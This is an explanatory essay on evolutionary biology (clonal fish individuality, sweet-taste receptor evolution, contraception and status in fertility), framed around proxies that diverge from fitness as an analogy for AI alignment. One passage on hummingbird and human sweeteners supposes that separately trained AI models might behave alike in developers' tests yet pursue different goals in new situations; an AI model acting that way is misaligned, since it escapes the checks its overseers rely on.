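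How well a trait does sometimes depends on how common it already is. Large male coho salmon fight for access to eggs, while small males hide behind rocks and dart in to fertilize the eggs. Small males do well when there are few of them, so they become more common until they get in one another's way and their numbers fall again.

Animals with the same genes and the same surroundings still behave differently. The Amazon molly is a fish that reproduces by cloning itself. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, put 26 genetically identical newborns into identical separate tanks and photographed each one every three seconds of the day for ten weeks. On the first day, about 65 percent of the variation in hourly swimming speed came from consistent differences between fish. These differences grew over the ten weeks,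 and a fish's speed in the first week predicted its speed in the tenth. Neither a fish's body size nor which mother it had explained the pattern. Chance events in the embryo are one possible cause, but small differences in the mothers' bodies or in the first hours after birth could also have contributed.

Such differences can also affect reproduction. In *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023) counted 2,522 offspring and found that some fish consistently had larger broods than others.

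People also learn from very different surroundings. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that childhood experience adjusts mechanisms that everyone has. A child who meets a lot of violence may become quicker to use it, because in the past a violent childhood usually meant a violent adulthood. Culture then supplies much of what people specifically want. In an example from Buller, someone who learns by copying others can use the same ability to pick a ripe peach and to decide what to look for in a husband, and will reach different answers in different villages. Tooby and Cosmides observe that people vary much more in their beliefs about gods and their taste in hats than in their wish to keep breathing, because differences such as taste in hats have little effect on reproduction.

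### Telling useful differences from noise

Some of these differences are accidents, but others help people reproduce, so people can differ without departing from fitness. A small salmon that hides behind a rock and a large one that fights in the open want different things, but if both leave the same number of descendants, neither would do better by living as the other does.

Tooby and Cosmides set a demanding test for claims of this sort about people, such as the claim that extraverts and introverts follow two strategies that selection keeps in balance. The traits that make up each type must work together to solve some problem, as size and aggressiveness do in a fighter. Each type must also do better when it is rarer, and a realistic model must predict a stable mixture close to the one that exists. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that had passed. A plausible story about how cautious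 and bold people need each other, the bold to push the cautious into things and the cautious to rescue the bold, does not meet these requirements.

A difference between people can be useful and correlate with genes even when everyone has the same mechanism behind it. Suppose all people have a mechanism that makes them aggressive when aggression is likely to work. Strong people will then be aggressive more often than weak people, and because strength is partly genetic, aggressiveness will appear to be partly genetic too. Tooby and Cosmides call this "reactive heritability". A twin study could show that aggressiveness runs in families, but not whether people differ in the mechanism or only in strength.

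Tooby and Cosmides thought most genetic differences in psychology were roughly neutral, meaning they had too little effect on fitness for selection to act on them. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro consider this implausible for personality, since personality affects how long people live and how many partners and children they have. The two views are closer than they look, because a trait can reduce survival but increase mating, or the reverse, and leave the number of descendants about the same. In many species, for example, bold animals die younger but mate more.

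### From a shared mechanism to a shared departure

If a change breaks the link between a proxy and fitness for a whole population, every individual with a mechanism that responds to that proxy goes wrong in the same direction, without needing to copy the others. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro give the example of seabirds that choose floating plastic over fish. Each bird makes the mistake separately, by following cues that used to indicate food.

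For a whole species to share a departure, both the mechanism and the change that misleads it have to be widespread. The kibbutz children had the normal human mechanism for avoiding incest, but few other children grew up as they did, so the mistake stayed local. Conversely, a change can reach everyone but affect only people with a particular disposition. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro suggest that restlessness and wandering attention may have been useful in dangerous natural surroundings and became a disorder when school became compulsory. Every child had to sit in a classroom, but only some found it very hard.

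Most real cases mix a shared departure with individual differences. Cheap fast food will push nearly everyone toward eating too much, but if some people have a stronger taste for fat, it will push them much further. It would be useful to know how much of the overall departure comes from the common push and how much from the differences between people.

### Splitting a departure into two parts

Suppose a trait can be measured on a scale, and one value on that scale, the target, would serve fitness best. For each person, take the gap between their value and the target and square it, so that overshooting and undershooting both count as positive. The average of these squares divides exactly into two parts:

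average squared gap = (average gap)² + variance.

The variance is the average squared distance between each person and the group's own average. The formula works because a person's gap from the target is the group's average gap plus that person's distance from the group average. Squaring the sum also produces a term that multiplies the two together, but distances from an average always add up to zero, so that term disappears. The first part of the result is the systematic departure, and the variance is the idiosyncratic part. (Researchers have used the same split on the errors of AI models.)

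Take an invented example in which the trait is how many hours a week people feel like exercising for its own sake. Five people are at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours. While they live by foraging, they get most of their exercise from finding food, and the best value is 4. The group is right on average, and the average squared gap is 2, all of it variance. Then they all take desk jobs, and the best value rises to 10. Their gaps are now 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 hours, and the average squared gap is

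(64 + 49 + 36 + 25 + 16)/5 = 38 = 6² + 2.

Nobody's inclinations have changed, so people differ exactly as much as before. But about 95 percent of the departure is now systematic, because the target moved for everyone at once.

Suppose a second group is at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 hours, with the target still at 10. The average squared gap is (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16)/5 = 8. The group's average is on target, so none of that 8 is shared and all of it is idiosyncratic. Four of the five people still miss the target, though someone who knew only the average would think nothing was wrong. Meeting only the person at 14 would also lead someone to badly misjudge the others.

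| Group | Target | Average squared gap | Systematic part | Idiosyncratic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 10 | 38 | 36 | 2 |
| 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Separating the shared part of a departure from the part that varies between people only works for a trait that people can have too much of as well as too little. The number of descendants doesn't qualify, because it can only fall short of the best available. The variance also has to reflect lasting differences between people. If each person answers one question on one day, passing moods will add to the variance, which is why Laskowski and colleagues measured each fish repeatedly.

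How much of a departure is systematic also depends on who is in the group. Suppose the people at 6 and 8 hours come from one culture, and the rest come from others. Those two alone have an average squared gap of 10, of which 9 is systematic and 1 is idiosyncratic. The departure is therefore mostly systematic within their culture, even though it was wholly idiosyncratic across the larger group.

### How finely to describe a goal

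The split also changes with the description of the goal, even when the behaviour stays the same. Suppose five people each eat five portions of dessert a week, and the best number for them would be zero. Each eats only one kind of dessert, such as baklava or ice cream, and no two eat the same kind. If we count all desserts, everyone is at 5, and the average squared gap is 25, all of it systematic. If we count only baklava, one person is at 5 and the other four are at 0. The average squared gap is then 5, of which 1 is systematic and 4 (80 percent) is idiosyncratic.

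Tooby and Cosmides make a similar point about fear of snakes. They propose that everyone has a mechanism for acquiring the fear, for instance by seeing other people afraid of a snake, but that it takes more to trigger it in some people than in others. On this view, people share the mechanism even though only some of them fear snakes. Tooby and Cosmides's dispute with Buller is partly about which of these two levels to call human nature, and arithmetic can't settle that question.

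The useful level of description depends on what one is trying to predict. Forecasting tooth decay requires only the total amount of sugar people eat, but deciding what to stock in a bakery requires knowing who likes baklava. It can be tempting to choose the level that gives the answer one wants, because any two people are the same under a vague enough description, such as "wants things that feel good", and different under a detailed enough one.

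## Sweet taste: experiments on infants and comparisons between species

Sweetness is the proxy writers on AI mention most often. Biologists have identified the receptor that detects sugar, tested newborns who had never been fed, and compared people with animals that lost the taste for sugar or evolved it independently.

### How the tongue detects sugar

Taste cells on the human tongue carry receptors, proteins that send a signal when certain molecules attach to them. The sweet receptor has two halves, encoded by the genes TAS1R2 and TAS1R3. *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds* (Baldwin, Toda and colleagues, 2014) notes that mice lacking either gene have a defective sense of sweetness. A related receptor combines the TAS1R3 half with one encoded by the gene TAS1R1. It detects amino acids, the building blocks of protein, and gives broth its savoury taste, called umami.

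The sweet receptor responds to any molecule that fits it, whether or not it supplies energy. For most of human history, the ones people consumed in quantity were the sugars in breast milk, fruit and honey, so someone who ate whatever tasted sweet got calories. Sucralose also fits the receptor, but the body can hardly break it down. Aspartame does contain energy, but it is so much sweeter than sugar that a drink needs only a trace of it.

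### What newborns do with sugar

Forestell and Mennella (2017), in *The Relationship Between Infant Facial Expressions and Food Acceptance*, review the work of Jacob Steiner, who pioneered the study of newborns' reactions to taste. Steiner put half-millilitre drops of different solutions on newborns' tongues and watched their faces. His sweet drops contained about 250 grams of sucrose per litre (0.73 moles), more than twice the sugar concentration of cola. When the infants tasted them, their faces relaxed and they began to suck and smile. Bitter quinine made them gape, and citric acid made them squint and purse their lips. According to King, who compares human tastes with those of other primates, 27 infants reacted in these ways before their first feed, and apes' reactions were almost identical.

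Steiner also tested infants born without most of the brain, including the cerebral cortex, and they made similar faces, so the reactions must come from the hindbrain, at the base of the skull. This makes it unlikely that infants learn them by watching adults. It also means that a relaxed face does not prove that an infant enjoys the taste as an adult would.

Steiner's early reports gave only general descriptions of the infants' faces. For *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities* (1983), raters scored videos double-blind, and stronger solutions produced more of the expressions typical of each taste. Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster later used a coding system that records the movement of individual facial muscles. Newborns who tasted sucrose at Steiner's concentration briefly wrinkled their noses or raised their cheeks, then relaxed and sucked. None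 of them smiled, so the smiles in the earlier reports may have depended on how the observers read the infants' faces. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, a review, reports that infants up to six months old show only 3 to 5 percent more expressions of liking for sucrose solutions than for water.

Evidence from drinking is easier to interpret than evidence from facial expressions. Newborns drink more of a sugar solution than of plain water, even at 0.05 moles per litre (about 17 grams per litre for sucrose). The two measures do not always agree. Newborns gape at urea, which is bitter, yet they drink as much weak sugar water with urea as without it, and start rejecting the mixture only at about two weeks old. For sweetness, however, the measures do agree. A 24 percent sucrose solution also reduces infants' pain during injections, apparently by activating the body's own opioids, which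 would be surprising if sugar only triggered a facial reflex.

These experiments cannot rule out that infants learn to like sweetness before birth. Taste buds appear about eight weeks after conception and seem to work by the last three months of pregnancy, so a newborn has already tasted the fluid in the womb. But nearly every fetus tastes this fluid, so a liking for sweetness that depended on it would still be common to nearly everyone.

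Learning after birth has clear effects on other tastes. Some infants, usually because of an allergy, drink a formula with partly broken-down proteins. It tastes bitter, sour and savoury. Forestell and Mennella describe a test of infants aged four to nine months who were fed bitter cereal. While eating it, 38 percent of breastfed infants and 25 percent of those on ordinary cow's milk formula gaped, but none of those on the bitter formula did.

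The effect of early experience on liking for sweetness is less clear. *Determinants of Sweetness Preference*, a review of human studies, reports that children who had drunk sweetened water as infants drank more of it at age two. But it made no difference to how much Kool-Aid, a sweet fruit-flavoured drink, two-year-olds drank. Children who had drunk Kool-Aid before drank more of it. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* describes a systematic review of 13 studies of early exposure to sweetness. Six found that it increased later intake of sweet food, and seven found no difference. Researchers controlled the exposure in ten of the studies, and seven of those ten found no effect. Children therefore seem to be born liking sweetness and to learn which foods and drinks they want to be sweet.

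### How much the liking varies

Ayres, Agranonik and colleagues (2012), in *Intrauterine Growth Restriction and the Fetal Programming of the Hedonic Response*, filmed 16 one-day-old preterm infants who received sucrose solution or water. Infants who had grown better in the womb responded more positively to the sugar, with a correlation of 0.864. Such a high correlation in so small a sample is probably an overestimate, and preterm infants may not be typical, but the result suggests that people's responses to sweetness can differ before they have eaten anything. *Developmental changes in the acceptance of the five basic tastes* found that, over their first year, infants came to differ more in their acceptance of every taste except salt.

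Adults also differ in how much sweetness they like. When researchers give people increasingly sugary solutions, some like each one more than the last, some prefer a moderate strength, and some dislike anything very sweet. Researchers often call the first group "sweet likers", though its size depends on the solutions and the cutoff they choose. A person who dislikes strong sugar water may still enjoy dessert, so the groups do not separate people who have the proxy from those who lack it.

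Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for somewhat under half of the variation in how much adults like strong sugar solutions. That figure describes differences between people, so it does not show whether the liking they share is inborn. The genes behind the differences also need not be the ones for the sweet receptor. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) reports that variants of the gene for one half of the receptor help explain why some strains of mice like sweet things more than others, but do not explain such differences between strains of rats.

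Nearly everyone starts life preferring sugar water to plain water. People later differ in how much sugar they like and which foods they want it in, but these differences are small compared with the preference they share.

### Animals that stopped tasting sugar

All humans inherited their sweet tooth from the same ancestors, so studying humans alone cannot show whether natural selection was likely to produce it. Other species provide more cases to compare.

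Cats show no preference between sugar water and plain water, according to *Cats and Carbohydrates*. Li and colleagues found the likely reason in the gene TAS1R2, which has lost 247 letters of DNA in cats. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and 247 is not a multiple of three, so the loss garbles everything after it, and the cell soon reaches a "stop" sequence. The researchers could not detect the gene's product in cats' taste buds, although TAS1R3 appeared to work normally.

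All six unrelated pet cats tested had the same deletion, as did a tiger and a cheetah. This suggests that the deletion happened once, in a common ancestor, so the eight animals are evidence of one loss rather than eight.

In 2012, Peihua Jiang and colleagues sequenced TAS1R2 in 12 species of Carnivora, the order that includes cats, dogs, bears and seals. The gene was broken in seven of them, all of which ate only meat or fish. The damage was in a different place in each species, so each lineage had lost the gene independently. In taste tests, Asian otters, whose gene is broken, showed no preference for sweet things, while spectacled bears, whose gene is intact, preferred sugars and some calorie-free sweeteners. Sea lions have little use for taste of any kind because they swallow their food whole, according to National Geographic's *A lack of taste*.

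Wolsan and Sato (2022) tested the link with diet more systematically in *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss*. They predicted that a species would keep the sweet receptor if it chewed food containing sugar, such as fruit or insects, and would lose it otherwise. They compared these predictions with genetic and behavioural evidence from 43 species of Carnivora.

| Diet | Lost the receptor | Kept the receptor |
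|---|---|---|
| Little sugar, or food swallowed whole | 27 species | 5 species |
| Food with sugar, chewed | 0 species | 11 species |

The 27 species that lost the receptor represent only 11 separate losses, because some related species inherited the same loss from a shared ancestor. Wolsan and Sato suggest that the five exceptions have not had enough time to lose the receptor, or that its proteins have other functions in the body. This could well be true, but it makes the prediction hard to refute, because any meat-eater that still has the receptor can be explained as not having lost it yet. The more convincing result is that none of the 11 species with sugar in their diet had lost the receptor.

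The pattern is weaker across mammals as a whole. In *Diversity and evolution of the vertebrate chemoreceptor gene repertoire*, Policarpo, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) found 17 independent losses of TAS1R2 in meat-eating lineages, six in plant-eating ones and two in omnivorous ones. Of 117 meat-eating species, 63 lacked the gene. Diet therefore affects how likely the loss is but does not determine it.

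Genes also don't perfectly predict what an animal can taste. Red pandas have a mutation in TAS1R3 that looks as if it should disable the gene, yet they respond to sweet substances. Some insect-eating bats are indifferent to common sugars even though their sweet-taste genes look intact.

A meat-eater probably gains nothing by losing its sweet receptor. Selection removes broken copies of TAS1R2 in fruit-eating animals because carriers choose food less well, but in an animal that never eats sugar, a broken copy does no harm and may spread by chance. *Unexpected loss of TAS1R1–TAS1R3 umami taste receptor function in carnivorous Lyncodontini mustelids* makes the same point about taste receptors in general: they are lost by chance, and the loss can come long after the change in diet. A proxy that stops being useful can therefore last for a very long time. A harmful one would disappear faster, but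 people have had cheap sugar for only a few centuries, so selection has had little time to act.

### Birds that began tasting it again

Birds descend from meat-eating dinosaurs, and researchers have not found TAS1R2 in any bird genome they have searched. Alligators, among birds' closest living relatives, still have it. Yet hummingbirds live largely on nectar and plainly like sugar.

Baldwin and colleagues put taste receptors from several birds into laboratory cells and exposed the cells to sugars and amino acids. The umami receptors of chickens and of swifts, the hummingbirds' closest relatives, responded to amino acids but not to sugar, while the hummingbird's version responded to sucrose, glucose and fructose. Replacing 19 amino acids in the chicken's TAS1R3 protein with those from the hummingbird's was enough to make it respond to sucrose when paired with the other half of the hummingbird's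 receptor. *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* dates the change in hummingbirds to at least 22 million years ago, after they split from swifts.

Next, Baldwin and colleagues tested whether the birds would drink something sweet that gave them no energy. Captive ruby-throated hummingbirds stopped drinking plain water after three or four licks, in about a quarter of a second, so they were judging by taste and not by any effect of digestion. Erythritol tastes sweet to them but gives them no energy, and they drank as much of it as they did of sucrose. They strongly preferred sucrose to aspartame, which does not activate their receptor. Only three or four captive birds took part, but wild Anna's hummingbirds in California made the same choices.

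The wild birds also rejected sucralose, even when the researchers mixed it with sugar. They shook their heads and spat, as hummingbirds do when they taste bitter plant chemicals. Sucralose activates the hummingbird receptor in laboratory cells, so something else about the taste presumably put them off.

Songbirds acquired a taste for sugar separately from hummingbirds. Yasuka Toda, Maude Baldwin and colleagues report in *Early origin of sweet perception in the songbird radiation* (2021) that the umami receptor changed to detect sugar once, early in songbird history. According to the Max Planck Society's *Songbirds like it sweet* (2021), the team reconstructed the receptors of extinct ancestors from those of living birds and tested more than a hundred variants to find which changes made the receptor respond to sugar. Few of these changes matched those in hummingbirds, and the main ones were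 in the other half of the receptor. Songbirds that eat mostly grain can still taste sugar, and the grain-eating species the team tested preferred sugar water to plain water.

Sugar tasting evolved once in songbirds and separately in hummingbirds, and a much older origin gave mammals their sweet receptor. The more than 4,000 songbird species, nearly half of all living birds, therefore count as one case. The two bird origins were not wholly independent, because both groups started with nearly the same umami receptor, which may have been the easiest thing to alter. If their common ancestor had lost that receptor as well as its sweet receptor, a taste for sugar might have been much harder to regain.

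Still, the comparison supports the idea that similar conditions can produce the same proxy more than once. It also shows that two versions of a proxy can give the same response to ordinary food but different responses to unfamiliar substances. People and hummingbirds both like the sugars in nectar, but aspartame tastes sweet to people and not to hummingbirds. If separately trained AI models were like this, they might behave alike in all their developers' tests but pursue different things in new situations.

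### Signals stronger than the real thing

Erythritol gives a hummingbird a sweet taste without the food that this taste used to signal. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, who helped found the study of animal behaviour, showed in the mid-twentieth century that animals can also prefer an exaggerated signal to the natural one.

Tinbergen offered oystercatchers, a kind of shorebird, a choice between their own eggs and a giant dummy egg. The birds tried to sit on the dummy, although it was far too big for them. He also tested herring gull chicks, which beg for food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's bill. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

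Oystercatchers never laid eggs that big, so there was no selection for an upper limit on the preference. If larger eggs were usually healthier, preferring the larger egg worked well enough. The preference for sweetness may be similar. Wild fruit is only so sweet, so a preference for the sweetest fruit available did not need an upper limit until people started making confectionery.

These experiments show how animals' preferences work, but not how often those preferences lead animals to have fewer offspring. An oystercatcher rarely finds a giant egg unless a biologist puts it there. People are unusual because they make exaggerated signals for themselves and sell them to one another.

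### Whether sucralose takes people further from fitness

The book by Yudkowsky and Soares uses sucralose as an example of a preference diverging from what natural selection favoured. A LessWrong post, *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, objects that sucralose is "like a patch" that brings people closer to what selection favoured. The reviewer argues that selection favoured reproduction, and that eating energy-rich food was only a means to it. In rich countries, a taste for sweet food now leads people to eat too much of it, which the reviewer considers terrible for health and fertility. The reviewer adds that nobody starves or fails to have children because they are too busy eating sweetener.

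Much of this is right. Drinking diet cola is hardly a departure from fitness for someone who already gets enough food. They are unlikely to have fewer descendants than if they drank water, and they might have slightly more than if they drank ordinary cola. Sucralose would be a poor choice for the few buyers who are starving.

Sucralose shows that people want the taste itself. If they wanted the calories, a drink without any would disappoint them. Instead, people developed sweeteners to keep the taste and avoid the energy. This supports the claim that selection gave people a desire for a proxy, whether or not satisfying it leaves them with fewer descendants. The reviewer also accepts that it would have been hard to predict from first principles that people would like sucralose.

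Sugar itself is a better candidate for a departure from genetic fitness, but the evidence that it harms health is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces the number of children people have. Sugar feeds the bacteria that cause tooth decay. In trials, people given sugared drinks tend to gain more weight than people given artificially sweetened ones. Excess weight makes type 2 diabetes and heart disease more likely, but these diseases mostly appear after people have had their children. Bad teeth at fifty also have little effect on how many descendants someone leaves, except perhaps by making that person less able to help with grandchildren.

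Sugar may also affect reproduction. Obesity can disrupt ovulation and is associated with poorer sperm quality. Some studies of couples trying to conceive have found that those who had more sugared drinks took longer. But people who drink a lot of soda tend to differ in income, diet and smoking, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for those differences. Couples who take longer to conceive also don't necessarily have fewer children.

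Suppose a couple has a 20 percent chance of conceiving each month, and a sugary diet cuts it by a fifth, to 16 percent. Their chance of conceiving within a year falls from

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93 percent to 1 − 0.84¹² ≈ 88 percent.

Within two years, it falls only from 99.5 to 98.5 percent. If they want two children and start in their twenties, they will very probably still have two. The loss would be larger for a couple who started late or already had trouble conceiving, and larger still for people who wanted as many children as possible.

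If sugar reduces reproduction only slightly, replacing it with sucralose can raise fitness only slightly. The reviewer may be right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is probably small. The number of children people want and when they start trying to have them probably matter far more than what they drink.

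## Contraception and status: what birth records show

Contraception affects how many children people have far more than sweeteners do. Some countries' birth records are good enough for researchers to follow families for generations.

### Births and contraception worldwide

Demographers usually summarize births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at the rate that women of that age did in a given year. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) puts the world rate for 2024 at 2.2, down from about 5 in the 1960s and 3.3 in 1990. A rate of about 2.1, called the replacement level, keeps a population the same size in the long run if few people die young and nobody migrates. In 2024 the rate was below 2.1 in 131 of 237 countries and territories, and those 131 had 68 percent of the world's people. It was below 1 in China,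 South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine.

These figures come from the 2024 revision of the UN's population estimates, which is still the UN Population Division's main set, although it has published shorter reports in 2026. The revision projects that the world rate will reach 2.1 in 2050 and 1.8 in 2100. The IntelliNews article *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that the world rate has already fallen below replacement, much earlier than the UN projects. It also gives a newer figure for Singapore, where the rate fell to 0.87 in 2025.

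Some of the decline may be temporary, because the fertility rate falls while women postpone having children, even if they eventually have just as many. But 21 countries and territories were already below 2.1 births per woman by 1970, and postponement alone is unlikely to explain such a long period of low fertility.

Contraceptive use has grown as fertility has fallen. The United Nations (2025) counted 871 million users of modern methods, such as pills, implants and sterilization, in 2024, up from 552 million in 1994. Nearly 78 percent of women aged 15 to 49 who wanted to avoid pregnancy used a modern method, but more than 250 million did not.

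A low birth rate shows a departure from fitness only if couples could have left more descendants by having larger families. The population totals that Cannell and TekhneMakre argued about also don't show a departure by themselves.

### When avoiding a birth raises fitness

People limited births long before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. Ancient Egyptian medical texts contain recipes for contraceptive pessaries, and the Book of Genesis mentions withdrawal. According to the United Nations, the decline in fertility in Europe and North America began in the nineteenth century and ended by the early or middle twentieth. Couples achieved most of this decline through late marriage, abstinence, withdrawal and abortion. Many people already wanted small families before the pill made them easier to have.

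Avoiding a birth can also increase the number of descendants a person leaves, as it might for a forager who has to carry her children from camp to camp. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, explains that an animal reproducing at the maximum possible rate would not succeed in the real world, because its young also need care and food. Suppose that each extra child in a family lowers every child's chance of surviving to become a parent by 10 percentage points:

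| Children born | Chance that each becomes a parent | Expected number who become parents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 percent | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50 percent | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20 percent | 1.6 |

In this invented case, parents do best with five children. Frequent breastfeeding also spaces births without any decision by the parents, because it delays the return of ovulation.

Historical records offer some evidence of this trade-off. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and found evidence that mothers traded the number of their children against how well those children did. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* reports that when Spanish villagers started to finish having children at a younger age, their children grew taller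 on average. Height is a sign of good nutrition, but taller children do not necessarily have more children of their own.

Some researchers have used the same reasoning to argue that small modern families are good for fitness. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains that raising a child has become more expensive because children no longer help produce food, relatives are less available to look after them, and competing for jobs takes years of schooling. Parents who have two children and educate them well might therefore have more grandchildren or great-grandchildren than parents who have four.

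Parents who have two children instead of four, and invest more in each, will have more grandchildren only if each of the two has, on average, more than twice as many children as each of the four would have had. A better school and a larger inheritance would have to more than double a person's family size, in societies where educated people often have fewer children.

### Swedish families over four generations

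Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this idea in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, using data on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. Hospital and census records provided information on their parents, and national registers identified nearly all their biological descendants up to the end of 2009. The parents had 3.2 children on average, the people born at the hospital had 1.7, and their children had 1.8.

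The researchers measured social success by school marks, university entrance and income. They measured reproductive success by survival to age 16, marriage before 40 and number of children. To estimate each person's long-term fitness, they predicted how many more children each living descendant would have and multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the person. For example, a grandchild expected to have 1.2 more children would add 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 to the total.

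Small families did bring social success. People with at most one sibling had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more, even after adjustment for their parents' social position. They were also more likely to go to university and earned more. The advantage was greatest in families that were already well off, and some of it lasted another two generations.

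But small families did not lead to more descendants. Children from large families were somewhat more likely to die young, but in later generations the descendants of small families were no more likely to survive or marry, and they did not have more children. The number of grandchildren a person had rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children, even among people with the largest families. The number of children also correlated at 0.84 with estimated long-term fitness. The best family size for fitness was therefore far above the average of 1.7.

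In the study, descendants of high-status parents started having children later, so their newest generation was less complete by 2009. A researcher who counted only great-grandchildren would have wrongly concluded that low status greatly increased reproduction, although the completed generations showed no such effect.

One weakness is that nobody assigned people to have large or small families. People who were healthy and had plenty of help may have had more children and also raised them better, which would hide part of the disadvantage of having an extra child. Goodman and colleagues found the same straight-line relationship within both richer and poorer families, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The hidden disadvantage would also have to be enormous to make two children better than four.

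Another possibility is that status raises fitness only in a disaster. James Boone and Karen Kessler argued in *More Status or More Children?* (1999) that high-status families may survive famines and other crises more often, so having fewer children to keep status could raise fitness over many generations. Sweden had no such crisis between 1915 and 2009. But a family that had two children instead of four would need a survival advantage of more than two to one to catch up, and the crisis would have to come while its descendants still had higher status. In the Swedish data, the size of the original parents' family explained 2 percent of the variation in their children's education but only 0.3 percent among their great-grandchildren.

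The study covers one part of a country with an unusually strong welfare state, and in a poorer country an extra child might harm its siblings' prospects more. Still, Goodman and colleagues note that shorter studies in other rich countries found similar results. For most people in rich countries, having one or two children when they could raise more is probably a real departure from genetic fitness.

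### Why parents might prefer fewer children

If small families do not bring more descendants, people must want them for some other reason. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed that people evolved to strive for wealth and status and to weigh them against having more children. For most of human history, status helped people and their children reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost unlimited money and time on a child's success, but nearly all children survive anyway. The same motives then lead parents to have fewer children without gaining more descendants.

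A survey of British mothers fits this account. Lawson and Mace, in *Optimizing Modern Family Size* (2010), report that mothers with low incomes and little education perceived the greatest economic cost in having a second child. For every child after that, richer and better-educated mothers perceived the greatest cost, although they could most easily afford to feed another. This would be hard to explain if these mothers wanted only to keep their children alive and healthy. It makes more sense if they compare their children with those of other successful people.

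*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares evolutionary explanations and describes Kaplan's explanation as one of several that treat low fertility as bad for fitness. Another is that natural selection gave people a desire for sex but no mechanism for choosing the best family size, and contraception then separated sex from reproduction. The two explanations are compatible, but contraception cannot be the complete explanation, because people also have to want to use it.

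### Status and men's reproduction before industry

Kaplan's account requires that status once helped people reproduce. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies of foragers, herders and farmers. Some studies measured a man's status directly, by his political influence, and others measured things that tend to bring status, such as strength, hunting skill or wealth. The studies measured reproduction with counts such as the number of his wives, affairs, children or surviving children.

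The average correlation between men's status and reproduction was 0.19. Status would explain only about 4 percent of the variation in men's reproduction (0.19² ≈ 0.036), but natural selection can act on small advantages if they last for many generations. The correlation was about 0.18 among both foragers and settled farmers, so it did not depend on the large differences in wealth that came with farming. Status was linked more closely to how many children men had than to how many of those children survived.

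The same comparison gave a correlation of 0.80 between rank and mating for male monkeys and apes. The human figure also includes results on child deaths and the qualities of wives, so the real difference may be smaller than it looks.

The analysis did not cover women, and present-day foragers may live differently in important ways from the people among whom human motives evolved. Causation could also run the other way, since a man with many children may gain allies and influence through them. Status also did not always help. Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors did not, though both peoples live by gardening in the Amazon. Even so, an average advantage in so many societies makes it plausible that selection favoured men who wanted status.

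### Status in industrial societies

Daniel Vining argued in *Social versus Reproductive Success* (1986) that modern societies did not fit this pattern. Liu and Lummaa (2013) summarize his challenge as the observation that high-status families did not turn their greater resources into more children. If people had evolved to use status for reproduction, rich people should have had the largest families. Vining called this mismatch the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, which explained social behaviour by its effects on fitness.

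The Canadian researcher Daniel Pérusse proposed an answer in *Cultural and Reproductive Success in Industrial Societies* (1993). Selection could have given men desires for status and sex without a separate desire for many children. Status might then still lead to more sex, while contraception prevents most of the births. Pérusse asked several hundred French-speaking men in Quebec about their partners and how often they had sex, then estimated how many conceptions would have resulted without contraception.

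The men's status had no clear relationship with the number of children they had. It was strongly related to the number of conceptions they might have had, and in the strongest result it explained 62 percent of the variation in that number. This is about what we would expect if contraception had broken the link between a proxy and fitness but left the proxy in place.

The 62 percent is probably too high, because men may exaggerate their sex lives, and men who care about status may exaggerate more. Pérusse also combined income, education and occupation into one measure, which can hide their different effects. Researchers who use sexual partners as a substitute for births have to assume that having more partners led to more births in the past. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* notes that even in societies without contraception, this link depends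 on customs such as whether men can have several wives.

Better data on births have since weakened Vining's claim about men. In *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans* (2008), Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet found that British men with higher incomes had somewhat more children, mainly because poorer men were more often childless. Von Rueden and Jaeggi list similar findings from other industrial countries, and Goodman and colleagues also found more childlessness among Swedish men from poor families. Among fathers, income made much less difference to the number of children. Poverty may cause childlessness by making a man less attractive as a partner, though illness could also cause both poverty and childlessness.

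For women, the relationship between status and number of children is usually weaker or negative. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that Chilean women of higher social position had fewer children. Long education and a demanding career take up years in which women could have had children, while men can more easily become fathers later. Studies that combine the sexes can therefore show no effect even when status has opposite effects in men and women.

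Combining data from different places can also hide the relationship between wealth and family size. *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia* found that women in cities had the fewest surviving children, but that within every region richer women had more than poorer ones. Suppose poor villagers have four children and rich villagers have five, while poor city-dwellers have two and rich city-dwellers have three. If even the poor city-dwellers are richer than the rich villagers, wealth will seem to reduce family size in the country as a whole, although richer people have more children in both places.

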